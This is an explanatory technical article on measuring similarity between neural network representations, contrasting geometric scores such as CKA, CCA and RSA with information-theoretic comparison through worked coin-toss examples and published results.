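# CKA and the limits of comparing neural representations by geometry rather than by information

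## What it means to compare two representations

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron computes a number, its activation. The activations of one layer together form that layer's representation of the input. Researchers compare representations to learn whether two networks that perform a task equally well do it in the same way, whether a layer in one network corresponds to a layer in another, or what further training has changed. Most of them compare geometrically, treating a layer's representations of many inputs as a cloud of points and measuring how similar two clouds are in shape. The usual measure in machine learning is centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1. A comparison based on information theory instead considers what an observer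 could learn about the input from each representation, regardless of where the points lie. The two methods can give opposite results for the same pair of networks.

### Activation matrices and unmatched neurons

Every comparison starts from an activation matrix, a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. A layer of 512 neurons that processes 10,000 images yields 10,000 rows and 512 columns. The experimenter then runs the same images through the second network, so each row corresponds to the same image in both matrices. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which brought CKA to the study of neural networks, defines the problem as measuring, with a single number, how similar two matrices are when they have the same number of rows but possibly different numbers of columns. The paper first centres each column by subtracting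 the neuron's average activation, so raising a neuron's activation by the same amount on every input does not affect the result.

The columns do not correspond in the way the rows do. Two neurons in a hidden layer can be swapped, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, without changing the function the network computes. Since training starts from random weights, there is no reason to expect two runs of the same recipe to put the same feature in the same column.

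Reordering the columns would solve this if every neuron had a counterpart in the other network. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues looked for such counterparts by pairing neurons one to one, matching one neuron with several, and matching groups with groups. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018), Wang and colleagues counted two sets of neurons as a match if each neuron in either set was, to within some tolerance, a weighted sum of neurons in the other. Even with this looser criterion, almost no single neuron or small set had a match, whether near the input or the output.

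Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) note in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* that a feature may depend on several neurons at once, which is one reason the neurons in two networks may not match one to one. Suppose one network has a neuron that tracks how red an object is and another that tracks how round it is. In a second network, one neuron tracks redness plus roundness and the other tracks redness minus roundness. No neuron in one network matches a neuron in the other, but we can calculate the two values in either network from the two values in the other. If we draw each object as a point, with one axis per neuron, the second network's pattern is a somewhat enlarged mirror image of the first's.

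### Variance, principal components and linear decoders

A cloud of points rarely spreads equally in all directions. The variance of a neuron is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean, and variance can be measured the same way along any direction through the cloud, whether or not a neuron lies along it. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. In a cloud shaped like a cigar, the first component runs along the length and accounts for nearly all the variance.

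Kornblith's group trained two networks of the same design from different random weights and found that their largest principal components were similar. Distances between inputs depend mainly on the largest components, so the distances were similar too. This similarity is one of the main reasons to compare representations by their distances. But a component with little variance hardly affects the distances, even if a later layer relies on it heavily.

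A linear decoder is a weighted sum of activations that an experimenter trains to predict some property of the input. To detect animals, for example, the experimenter fits one weight per neuron so that the sum is high for pictures with animals and low for the rest. Geometrically, the decoder projects each picture's activations onto a line and divides the line at a threshold. A neuron in the next layer also starts by computing a weighted sum, so the network could immediately use any property that a linear decoder can predict.

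A linear probe's failure is harder to interpret, because the information may still be in the layer. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, each either on or off, and the probe must identify the inputs for which exactly one is on. The four possible activation patterns form the corners of a square, and the two target patterns sit at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two. The probe fails even though the two activations together determine the answer.

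### How much information, and which

Let the input X be two tosses of a fair coin, written as two bits. Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the uncertainty about X before it is observed. Here it is 2 bits, because there are four outcomes, each with probability 1/4. Mutual information, I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z), is the part of that uncertainty that a representation Z removes, where H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after observing Z. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) uses the same definition for the information that a brain response conveys about a stimulus.

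If one network keeps only the first toss and another keeps only the second, each leaves the observer with two equally likely possibilities, so each carries 1 bit about the input. The amounts are equal, but an observer of either network knows nothing about the toss that the other keeps.

Conditional mutual information detects the difference. It measures how much one variable tells an observer about another when the observer already knows a third: I(X;Z₂|Z₁) = H(X|Z₁) − H(X|Z₁,Z₂). If Z₁ is the first toss and Z₂ is the second, this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If Z₂ were the first toss with 0 and 1 exchanged, it would still carry 1 bit about the input but add nothing to Z₁. The table compares several codes with a network that keeps the first toss.

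| Code | Bits about the input | Bits shared with the first toss | Bits added to the first toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First toss, 0 and 1 exchanged | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second toss | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether the tosses differ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both tosses | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) use this quantity to test whether two representations carry the same information, which they do when neither adds anything about the input to what the other provides. None of these quantities depends on how hard the information is to extract. A code that any linear decoder could read counts the same as one that takes a page of calculation to decode, provided that the observer can decode it at all.

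### How geometry became the usual basis

Comparing representations by distances owes much to the study of perception. Edelman (1998), in *Representation is representation of similarities*, argued that a visual system can represent shapes without holding a replica of each one, as long as similarities among its internal states mirror similarities among the shapes. The psychologist Roger Shepard had called this second-order isomorphism. For example, the internal state for a square should be closer to the state for a rectangle than to the state for something unrelated, but it need not be square itself.

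Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, made a similar proposal in response to a debate in the philosophy of mind. Paul Churchland had suggested that closeness in a network's activation space captures similarity of meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could say when two networks, with different weights and perhaps different numbers of neurons, had the same space. Laakso and Cottrell replied that the axes don't need to correspond as long as the distances between inputs do. They computed the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and correlated the two lists. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either space doesn't change the result.

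In one experiment, small networks learned to sort colour samples into five named colours, with the light readings encoded in four different ways. Networks trained on the same encoding from different random weights gave correlations above 0.87. Across three of the encodings the correlations still exceeded 0.8, and networks with different numbers of hidden neurons were also similar. However, some of this agreement was there from the start, since two of the encodings were almost perfectly correlated before any training and all the networks learned the same five labels.

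The matching problem was worse for neuroscientists, who wanted to compare the units of a computer model with recordings from single cells, or with voxels, the small volumes of tissue that a brain scanner measures. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed comparing a table of pairwise dissimilarities from the brain with one from the model, a method known as RSA. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, point out that a direct mapping between voxels and model units can be difficult to establish and generally needs a separate set of experimental data. RSA needs neither the mapping nor the extra data. The method spread widely, and *The topology of representational geometry* counts more than 3,300 citations of the 2008 paper.

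For a time, machine learning researchers preferred measures based on correlation. In 2017 Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA, which keeps the principal components that account for a set share of each network's variance, then uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to find the weighted sums in one network that correlate best with weighted sums in the other. Kornblith's group returned to tables of pairwise similarities. Their measure, CKA, centers two such tables and takes the cosine between them. Their main evidence was a test in which a good measure should pair each layer of a network with its counterpart in a network of the same design trained from different random weights. CKA did this reliably, unlike the methods based on CCA.

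In *Mind over metrics*, a 2026 article in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Alex Williams called CKA the "de facto standard" in machine learning, though he also cited a review documenting well over 30 methods in use. Much of the appeal is practical. A table of distances needs no labels or trained decoder, and layers of 64 and 2,048 neurons give tables of the same size when the inputs are the same. Mutual information is generally hard to estimate, as Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge, and Kornblith and colleagues called it "not useful" for comparing representations.

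Distances also seem to bear on what later layers can read. A linear decoder depends on one projection of the cloud of points. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the full table of distances captures what is available in any linear projection, once the researcher has transformed the data so that noise is equal in all directions. But a single score for the agreement between two tables discards most of the detail, so a high score does not mean that the same decoders will suit both networks.

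### Conclusions that rest on CKA

Nguyen's group trained ResNets, a family of image classifiers, of many widths and depths and computed CKA between every pair of layers within each network. In the larger networks, CKA rated a long run of consecutive layers as nearly identical. This "block structure" also appeared in narrower networks trained on less data, which links it to a network's size relative to its training data. A single principal component accounted for most of the variance within the block, and removing it almost eliminated the block from the CKA scores. Layers outside the block resembled their counterparts in other networks, but layers inside it differed from one network to another. The group could delete some of the block's layers with little loss of accuracy, which is evidence of redundancy that does not depend on CKA.

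CKA has also shaped the common view of vision transformers, image models built on the attention mechanism of language models. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used it to compare them with convolutional networks, an older design whose early layers combine only nearby pixels. The transformers' layers were much alike throughout, whereas the convolutional layers fell into distinct stages. As measured by CKA, the convolutional network needed roughly the lower half of its layers to compute representations similar to those in the lowest quarter of the transformer's layers. The team then trained transformers in which one block lacked skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a layer's input forward unchanged. Layers before that block were no longer similar to layers after it, so the skip connections are a cause of the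 uniformity. Researchers still use CKA this way on new designs. *Norm or Direction?* (2026) applies it to the image models VMamba and MambaOut, and finds that VMamba's final layers score low even against VMamba's own earlier ones.

Research on forgetting is perhaps the most instructive about what a change in CKA means. A network that learns a new task often gets much worse at an old one, and in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) investigated which layers were responsible. They trained networks on five classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then on the other five, and used CKA to compare each layer before and after the second round. Layers near the input hardly changed, while those near the output changed a great deal. Resetting the highest layers to their earlier weights significantly raised accuracy on the old classes,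 so the changes CKA detected did matter to performance.

Whether those layers had lost their information about the old classes is a separate question. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) points out that if training merely shuffled the neurons that feed the final classifier, accuracy on the old task would collapse even though the layer had lost no information. (CKA ignores the order of neurons, so it would not register the shuffle.) The paper therefore measures forgetting by training a fresh linear decoder on the old task's data before and after the new training. In one experiment, a network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then on indoor scenes, birds and flowers. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell heavily with the old classifier but much less with a fresh decoder. The paper also objects that a fall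 in CKA does not show whether new training has harmed the old task or helped it.

### Arrangement and content

Training can change a layer by rearranging its information or by destroying some of it. A geometric score measures both kinds of change on the same scale, so the score alone doesn't show which occurred. In The Transmitter, Williams makes a similar distinction between one system carrying the information needed to reconstruct another and two systems organising that information in the same way.

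Suppose network A has two neurons that record two coin tosses, the first as 0 or 10 and the second as 0 or 1. Network B records the same tosses with the scales swapped, so the first is 0 or 1 and the second is 0 or 10. Both tosses can be recovered from either network, so the networks carry the same information, but the distances between their representations differ. In network A, inputs that differ only in the first toss are 10 apart, and inputs that differ only in the second are 1 apart. In network B, these distances are reversed.

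Deleting the neuron for the second toss from the original network removes half of the representation's information about the input but barely changes the shape of the cloud. Inputs that differ in both tosses were 10.05 apart and are now 10 apart. Inputs that differ only in the first toss stay the same distance apart, while those that differ only in the second were 1 apart and now have the same representation.

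## How CKA and related measures score geometry

Networks A and B both record the two coin tosses, but A records the first toss at a larger scale and B the second. Linear CKA gives them a score of 0.02 out of 1, even though they hold the same information. It gives a score of 0.99995 to A and a copy of A that has lost the neuron for the second toss, and with it half the information.

### Linear CKA step by step

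The damaged copy is network C, and the inputs are the four possible outcomes of the two tosses: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Network A's activations are (0, 0), (0, 1), (10, 0) and (10, 1). Its neurons average 5 and 0.5, so centring gives (−5, −0.5), (−5, 0.5), (5, −0.5) and (5, 0.5).

The next step is to compute the kernel matrix, a table of the similarities between every pair of inputs. Linear CKA measures similarity by the dot product, which multiplies two inputs' activations neuron by neuron and adds the results. For 00 and 01 in network A, the dot product is (−5)(−5) + (−0.5)(0.5) = 24.75. A large positive entry means that two inputs lie in similar directions from the centre of the cloud, and a large negative entry means opposite directions. If X is the centred activation matrix, the kernel matrix is XXᵀ. The row for input 00 is as follows.

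| Network | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.25 | 24.75 | −24.75 | −25.25 |
| B | 25.25 | −24.75 | 24.75 | −25.25 |
| C | 25 | 25 | −25 | −25 |

The other three rows hold the same numbers in a different order. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares two networks by multiplying the entries in matching positions, adding up the products, and dividing by (n − 1)², where n is the number of inputs. For A and B, each row contributes 25.25² − 24.75² − 24.75² + 25.25² = 50, so the four rows give 200 and the HSIC is 200/9, or about 22.2. Gretton and colleagues proposed HSIC in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent.

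HSIC depends on the overall scale of the activations. Doubling every activation in one network multiplies it by four. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by each network's HSIC with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

The factor (n − 1)² cancels. The sum of products is 10,001 for A with itself and for B with itself, so the CKA of A and B is 200/10,001, or 0.02. For A and C the sum is 10,000, and the CKA is 10,000/(√10,001 × √10,000), or 0.99995. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two kernel matrices when each is written as one long list of numbers.

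Kornblith and colleagues point out that the inner product of XXᵀ and YYᵀ also equals the sum of the squared dot products between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other. In A and B, the two neurons that record the same toss have a dot product of 10, and neurons that record different tosses have a dot product of 0, so the sum is 10² + 10² = 200. The score never falls below 0 because a sum of squares cannot be negative. Calculating the sum this way can also take much less computation. With 10,000 inputs, a kernel matrix has 100 million entries, but two layers of 512 neurons have only 262,144 pairs of neurons between them.

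The most common alternative to the dot product is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for two identical activation vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. With this kernel, the experimenter centres the kernel matrix K itself, because centring the activations is not enough. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) writes the centred matrix as HKH, where H = I − 11ᵀ/n. Multiplying by H on both sides makes every row and column sum to zero. Kornblith's group found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments.

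### CKA as CCA weighted by variance

After CCA finds the best-correlated pair of weighted sums, one from each network, it finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller network has no directions left. The score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares. Networks A and B score 1, because each toss in A correlates perfectly with the same toss in B and CCA ignores scale. A and C also score 1. C has only one neuron, so there is only one correlation to average, and the missing toss doesn't lower the score.

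The relation between CCA and CKA is clearest in terms of principal components. Let uᵢ be the inputs' positions along the i-th principal component of one network, rescaled to a list of length 1, and let λᵢ be the component's share of the spread, as a sum of squares before the rescaling. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for the other network, and let p be the number of neurons in the smaller one. Kornblith and colleagues show that

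mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

CCA and CKA both add up the squared overlaps between the two networks' components. CCA weights every squared overlap equally, whereas CKA multiplies each one by the variances of the two components. If a component has a tenth of the largest component's variance in both networks, CKA therefore gives it a hundredth of the weight.

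In network A, the first toss has λ = 100 and the second has λ = 1. Comparing A with itself gives 100² + 1² = 10,001. The second toss contributes only 1 of that 10,001, so deleting it hardly changes the score. In network B, the values are swapped. Each toss is a large component in one network and a small one in the other, so comparing A with B gives only 100 × 1 + 1 × 100 = 200.

### Other geometric measures

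Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) divide most measures into two families. One family, which includes CCA, uses an explicit mapping between the neurons of two networks. The other, which includes CKA and RSA, compares tables of similarities between inputs.

SVCCA usually keeps enough principal components to explain 99% of the variance, then applies CCA. In network A, the first toss alone explains 100/101 of the variance, just over 99%, so SVCCA drops the second toss. In network B, it drops the first. It then compares two unrelated coin tosses and returns 0, whereas plain CCA returned 1.

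Procrustes distance measures how closely one cloud can fit another, and is the minimum of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections Q. If the networks have different numbers of neurons, the experimenter can add columns of zeros to the smaller matrix. The squared distance is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗, where ‖XᵀY‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. These values measure how strongly matched directions in the two clouds vary together. The numerator of CKA is the sum of their squares. Squaring gives the largest values more influence, so Procrustes distance is less dominated by a few large components than CKA is.

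Procrustes distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, so if one network is close to a second and the second is close to a third, the first and third cannot be far apart. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, point out that the usual scores based on CKA, RSA and CCA lack this property, which many clustering methods rely on.

RSA correlates two tables of distances, and those distances can be defined in several ways. The original version for brain data defined distance as one minus the correlation between two activity patterns, then compared the tables by Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the entries. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, that the choice of distance determines what RSA ignores. For example, rotating a cloud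 of activity patterns leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but can change the correlation between two patterns, because that correlation depends on each pattern's average across neurons.

Neighbourhood measures keep even less of the geometry. Mutual nearest neighbours finds the k closest inputs to each input in both networks, then averages the fraction of these neighbours that the networks share. It ignores the neighbours' distances and order. A and B share no neighbours with k = 1 (the input closest to 00, for example, is 01 in A and 10 in B), but they share all of them with k = 2.

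*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argues that different AI models are converging on similar representations, adopted this measure after CKA had shown only a very weak trend. It argues that CKA counts every pair of inputs, although the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The paper also tested a version of CKA that includes only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. As the neighbourhoods shrank, the trend between language and vision models grew stronger. The evidence therefore mainly shows convergence in which inputs are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that a rise in one score does not imply convergence in every aspect of the geometry.

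Topological RSA keeps more information than which stimuli are neighbours, but less than the full distances between them. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, set distances below a lower threshold to 0 and those above an upper threshold to 1, and scale the rest linearly between 0 and 1. They reason that differences among very small distances are mostly noise, and that once two stimuli are easy to tell apart, a larger distance between them makes them no easier to distinguish.

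For each measure, the table lists the transformations that leave it unchanged and its value for the coin-toss networks. Reordering the neurons is a special case of rotation and reflection, so it leaves every measure here unchanged. RSA uses Euclidean distances and Spearman correlation, CCA uses the mean squared correlation, and the neighbourhood measure uses k = 1.

| Measure | Rotation and reflection | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map | A and B (same information) | A and C (one toss lost) |
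|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear HSIC | Unchanged | Changes | Changes | 22.2 | 1,111.1 |
| Linear CKA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | 0.02 | 0.99995 |
| RSA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect fit) | Unchanged | Changes | Changes | 12.7 | 1.0 |
| CCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged only if it keeps the same components | 0 | 1 |
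| Mutual nearest neighbours | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | 0 | 1 |
| Topological RSA | Unchanged | Unchanged only if the thresholds scale with the distances | Changes | Depends on thresholds | Depends on thresholds |

A and B carry the same information, but every measure in the table except CCA ranks A and C as more alike. CCA scores the two pairs equally. Researchers have usually justified these measures by their invariances, though Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show that several can also be understood in terms of linear decoders.

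### When RSA and CKA are the same

RSA compares distances and CKA compares dot products. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, proves that this difference is superficial. The real difference between the methods is the centring step.

RSA gives exactly the same score as linear CKA if it uses squared Euclidean distances, centres both distance matrices and compares them by cosine. The squared distance between inputs i and j is Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, where K is the kernel matrix. Kᵢᵢ is constant along each row and Kⱼⱼ is constant down each column, so subtracting the row and column averages removes both terms and leaves −2 times the centred kernel matrix. The factor of −2 cancels when the cosine is taken.

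The equivalence extends to other kernels. With an RBF kernel, the corresponding squared distance is 2 − 2k(x, y), which is near 0 for close inputs and levels off at 2 for distant ones. CKA with this kernel is therefore a smooth form of topological RSA, again with centring added.

Most RSA studies omit the centring, which can change the score. Suppose one network places three stimuli at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 0. The two sets of positions are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances between stimuli are 1, 1 and 4 in the first network and 1, 1 and 0 in the second, so the uncentred score, which is the cosine between these two sets of distances, is 1/3. Williams reports that the uncentred score cannot fall below 1/3 for three points in a plane, so a value that looks like modest similarity may be the lowest possible. He leaves open whether centring is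 always desirable.

His proof does not cover Spearman correlation, which many RSA studies use. The variants can give very different scores. For the coin-toss networks A and B, the same two tables of squared distances give an uncentred cosine of 0.51, a Spearman correlation of 0.50, a Pearson correlation of −0.48 and a centred cosine of 0.02. Pearson correlation also centres the distances, but it subtracts a single average from all of them instead of one for each row and column.

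### The argument against ignoring every linear map

Raghu and colleagues made a good argument for CCA's broader invariance when they introduced SVCCA. Suppose we multiply a layer's activations X by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the next layer's weights W by the inverse of M. The next layer then computes XMM⁻¹W, which equals XW, so the network's output is the same for every input. A similarity measure arguably shouldn't register a change that has no effect on what the network does.

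Kornblith and colleagues acknowledge the force of this argument but give three reasons against it, the first of which is their Theorem 1. Let X and Y be activation matrices with n inputs and p neurons, both of rank n, which means that no input's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others'. This requires at least as many neurons as inputs. The theorem states that if a score s is unchanged by invertible linear maps of its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z, whatever the two networks have learned.

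The proof constructs a linear map that turns one network's representation, X, into the other's, Y. If p is greater than n, we add rows to X and Y until both are square and invertible, and call the results X′ and Y′. The matrix M = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and satisfies XM = Y. Since multiplying X by an invertible matrix doesn't change the score, s(X, Z) = s(XM, Z) = s(Y, Z).

The theorem applies even with two inputs. Suppose one network represents a cat as (1, 0) and a dog as (0, 1), while another represents them as (5, 5) and (5, 6). The matrix with rows (5, 5) and (5, 6) is invertible and maps the first representation onto the second. Such a map always exists for two neurons and two inputs, unless the two activation vectors in one of the networks lie on a single line through the origin. Centring the activations for n inputs lowers their maximum rank to n − 1, so the problem then arises with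 one neuron fewer.

This is a serious practical problem for convolutional networks, because some of their layers have more neurons than the training set has images. With a layer of 512 neurons and 10,000 inputs, CCA can still distinguish between networks. The theorem shows that CCA needs enough data, but not that its invariance is wrong in principle.

The second reason is that the scale of activations can affect training. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In a linear model, gradient descent makes the fastest progress along the directions of greatest variance. If the model has more weights than it needs, or if training stops early, the scale of the inputs also affects which solution it reaches. Stretching a layer's activations in one direction can therefore change the result of later training, though rotating them has no effect in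 the linear case. Kornblith and colleagues also cite the popularity of batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, as a sign that scale matters in practice.

This is a good reason to track scale when studying how networks learn. It is a weaker reason when comparing two trained networks because, as Raghu argued, the stretched network computes the same function if the next layer is adjusted to match.

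The third reason is the empirical finding that large principal components recur across trained networks, which makes scale a consistent feature of what networks learn. CCA gives two networks that match only in their small components the same score as two that match only in their large ones. Kornblith and colleagues also note that distances between activations have been useful elsewhere, such as in programs that redraw a photograph in the style of a painting.

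"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" concludes that a measure should ignore rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, and nothing broader. If the measure also ignored the scale of each neuron separately, it would ignore every invertible linear map, because every such map is a rotation or reflection, followed by a separate rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation or reflection. The paper's Theorem 1 would then apply to the measure.

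Williams and colleagues define a family of distances with a setting α, between 0 and 1, that controls how much the method evens out variance across directions before aligning two clouds. At α = 1, it leaves the variance unchanged and gives an angular form of Procrustes distance. At α = 0, it makes the variance equal in all directions, and the distance is the angle whose cosine is the average canonical correlation. Intermediate values fall between the two. The best setting depends on whether differences in variance matter to the question being studied. Kornblith and colleagues themselves call measuring similarity "an ill-defined problem" because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a score should capture.

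### The layer-matching test

Kornblith's group ran their layer-matching test on ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted a success if the two were at the same depth. They excluded the final output layer, which left nine candidates, so random guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

They repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers, so random guessing would succeed about 8% of the time. They took activations at four points within each sublayer, and the table gives the lowest and highest of the four results. Projection-weighted CCA is a variant of CCA that gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the original activations. Linear regression measures how much of one network's variance a linear map from the other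 can predict. The number after each RBF kernel is its width as a fraction of the median distance between inputs.

| Measure | Convolutional networks (% correct) | Transformers (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
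| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | – |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| CKA, RBF 0.2 | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
| CKA, RBF 0.4 | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| CKA, RBF 0.8 | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

On the convolutional networks, linear CKA was 99.3% accurate, while the CCA methods were close to guessing or worse. Linear HSIC differs from linear CKA only in lacking the final division, yet its accuracy was 22.2%. Sensitivity to variance therefore cannot by itself explain CKA's success.

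On the transformers, by contrast, every measure did much better than guessing, and CCA with squared correlations beat linear CKA at three of the four points. This may be partly because the transformers' layers all had the same width, unlike those of the convolutional networks. CCA cannot detect differences in feature scale, but CKA found a consistent one between the attention and feed-forward sublayers that alternate in a transformer.

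Later work has not shown that CKA is better than other measures. According to a survey by Klabunde and colleagues, several groups have run similar layer-matching tests with other measures, and none was consistently better than the rest. The survey describes ReSi, a benchmark that applied more than 20 measures to vision, language and graph models, and none did well across all its tests. Layer matching is also limited evidence because it tests only whether a measure ranks the corresponding layer above the others. A measure can do that without its values having any particular meaning. A CKA of 0.8 might be the highest in its row and still leave out much of what either layer contains.

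Kornblith's group also looked at which parts of two networks accounted for their high similarity scores. They took the principal components of one network and checked whether the other network's kernel matrix acted on them in the same way. It did for the largest components, but the networks shared far fewer dimensions than they had neurons. In the layer just before the output, they shared about ten, which is also the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

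They also had evidence besides CKA for another of their findings. When they made a convolutional network eight times deeper, its accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.9%, and more than half of its layers were very similar to the last layer by CKA. They then trained a linear classifier on each layer. The classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers added little that a linear classifier could use.

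### Independence and mutual information

Linear CKA can be zero even when two representations share information. HSIC began as a test of independence, and two variables are independent exactly when their mutual information is zero, but with a linear kernel HSIC measures only covariance. Suppose the input is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, one network's only neuron records the input, and another's records its square. The covariance between the neurons is zero, so linear HSIC and linear CKA are zero too. But the first neuron completely determines the second, and their mutual information is 0.92 bits.

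HSIC with a universal kernel, such as the RBF kernel, can detect nonlinear as well as linear dependence, because functions built from such a kernel can approximate any continuous function. If HSIC with universal kernels is zero for the full distribution of inputs, the two representations are independent.

When they are above zero, however, HSIC and mutual information measure dependence differently. Both compare how often pairs of activations occur together with how often they would if the networks were independent. Mutual information averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and this ratio stays the same if the activations are relabelled without merging any of them. HSIC measures the difference with a kernel, so its value depends on where the activations lie. For example, suppose a neuron records a coin toss as 0 or 1, with heads and tails as the two inputs. Comparing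 the neuron with itself using an RBF kernel of width 1 gives an HSIC of 0.15. If the neuron records the toss as 0 or 10 instead, HSIC is 1.00, although the mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

CKA's final division removes the difference in this example, since any representation has a CKA of 1 with itself. But the score still does not measure information. Networks A and B both encode the results of the two tosses, which are all the information there is, yet their linear CKA is 0.02.

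## What geometric similarity says about linear decoding

The changes that CKA ignores also make no difference to a linear decoder. Suppose the decoder has a constant term and a penalty on large weights. If we rotate, reflect or shift the cloud of activations and refit the decoder, its accuracy stays the same. Rescaling the whole cloud also leaves the accuracy unchanged if we adjust the strength of the penalty to match. But stretching or compressing the cloud in only one direction can change the accuracy. Reading a property from a compressed direction takes larger weights, so the penalty makes that property harder to decode.

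Linear decoding gives the best reason to think that geometry matters. If later layers read a representation through weighted sums, and large weights are penalised, the representation's geometry affects what those layers can use. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) prove that CKA is a normalised average of the agreement between linear decoders fitted to the two networks.

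### CKA as an average over decoding tasks

Let X and Y be the centred activation matrices of two networks for the same n inputs. A target z is a list of n numbers, one per input, such as +1 for each picture of an animal and −1 for the rest. A decoder with weights w produces the output Xw. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximise

zᵀXw/n − ½wᵀGw

The first term is large when the output rises and falls with the target. The second is a penalty, and the matrix G determines its form. For CKA, G is the identity matrix, so the penalty is half the sum of the squared weights.

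Setting the derivative to zero gives Xᵀz/n = Gw, so the best weights are w = G⁻¹Xᵀz/n. The decoder's output is then

Xw = K_X z, where K_X = XG⁻¹Xᵀ/n

When G is the identity, K_X is the kernel matrix XXᵀ divided by n. The best decoder for the second network likewise outputs K_Y z. The inner product of the two outputs is zᵀK_XK_Yz, which is large when both decoders give high values to the same inputs and low values to the same inputs.

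The last step is to average over targets. The inner product is a sum of terms zᵢzⱼ(K_XK_Y)ᵢⱼ, one for each pair of inputs. Suppose the target values for different inputs are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Then zᵢzⱼ averages 0 for two different inputs and 1 for an input paired with itself, so only the diagonal entries remain:

average of zᵀK_XK_Yz = Tr(K_XK_Y)

The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For symmetric matrices, Tr(K_XK_Y) equals the sum of the products of matching entries, which is the numerator of CKA up to a constant. Dividing Tr(K_XK_Y) by √(Tr(K_XK_X)Tr(K_YK_Y)) gives CKA.

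For the coin-toss networks, four targets are enough to meet these conditions: the first toss, the second toss, whether the tosses differ, and a constant. Every value of each target is +1 or −1, and the average gives all four targets equal weight.

| Target | Output from A | Output from B | Inner product, A and B | Inner product, A with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First toss | ±25 | ±0.25 | 25 | 2,500 |
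| Second toss | ±0.25 | ±25 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Whether the tosses differ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 12.5 | 625.06 |

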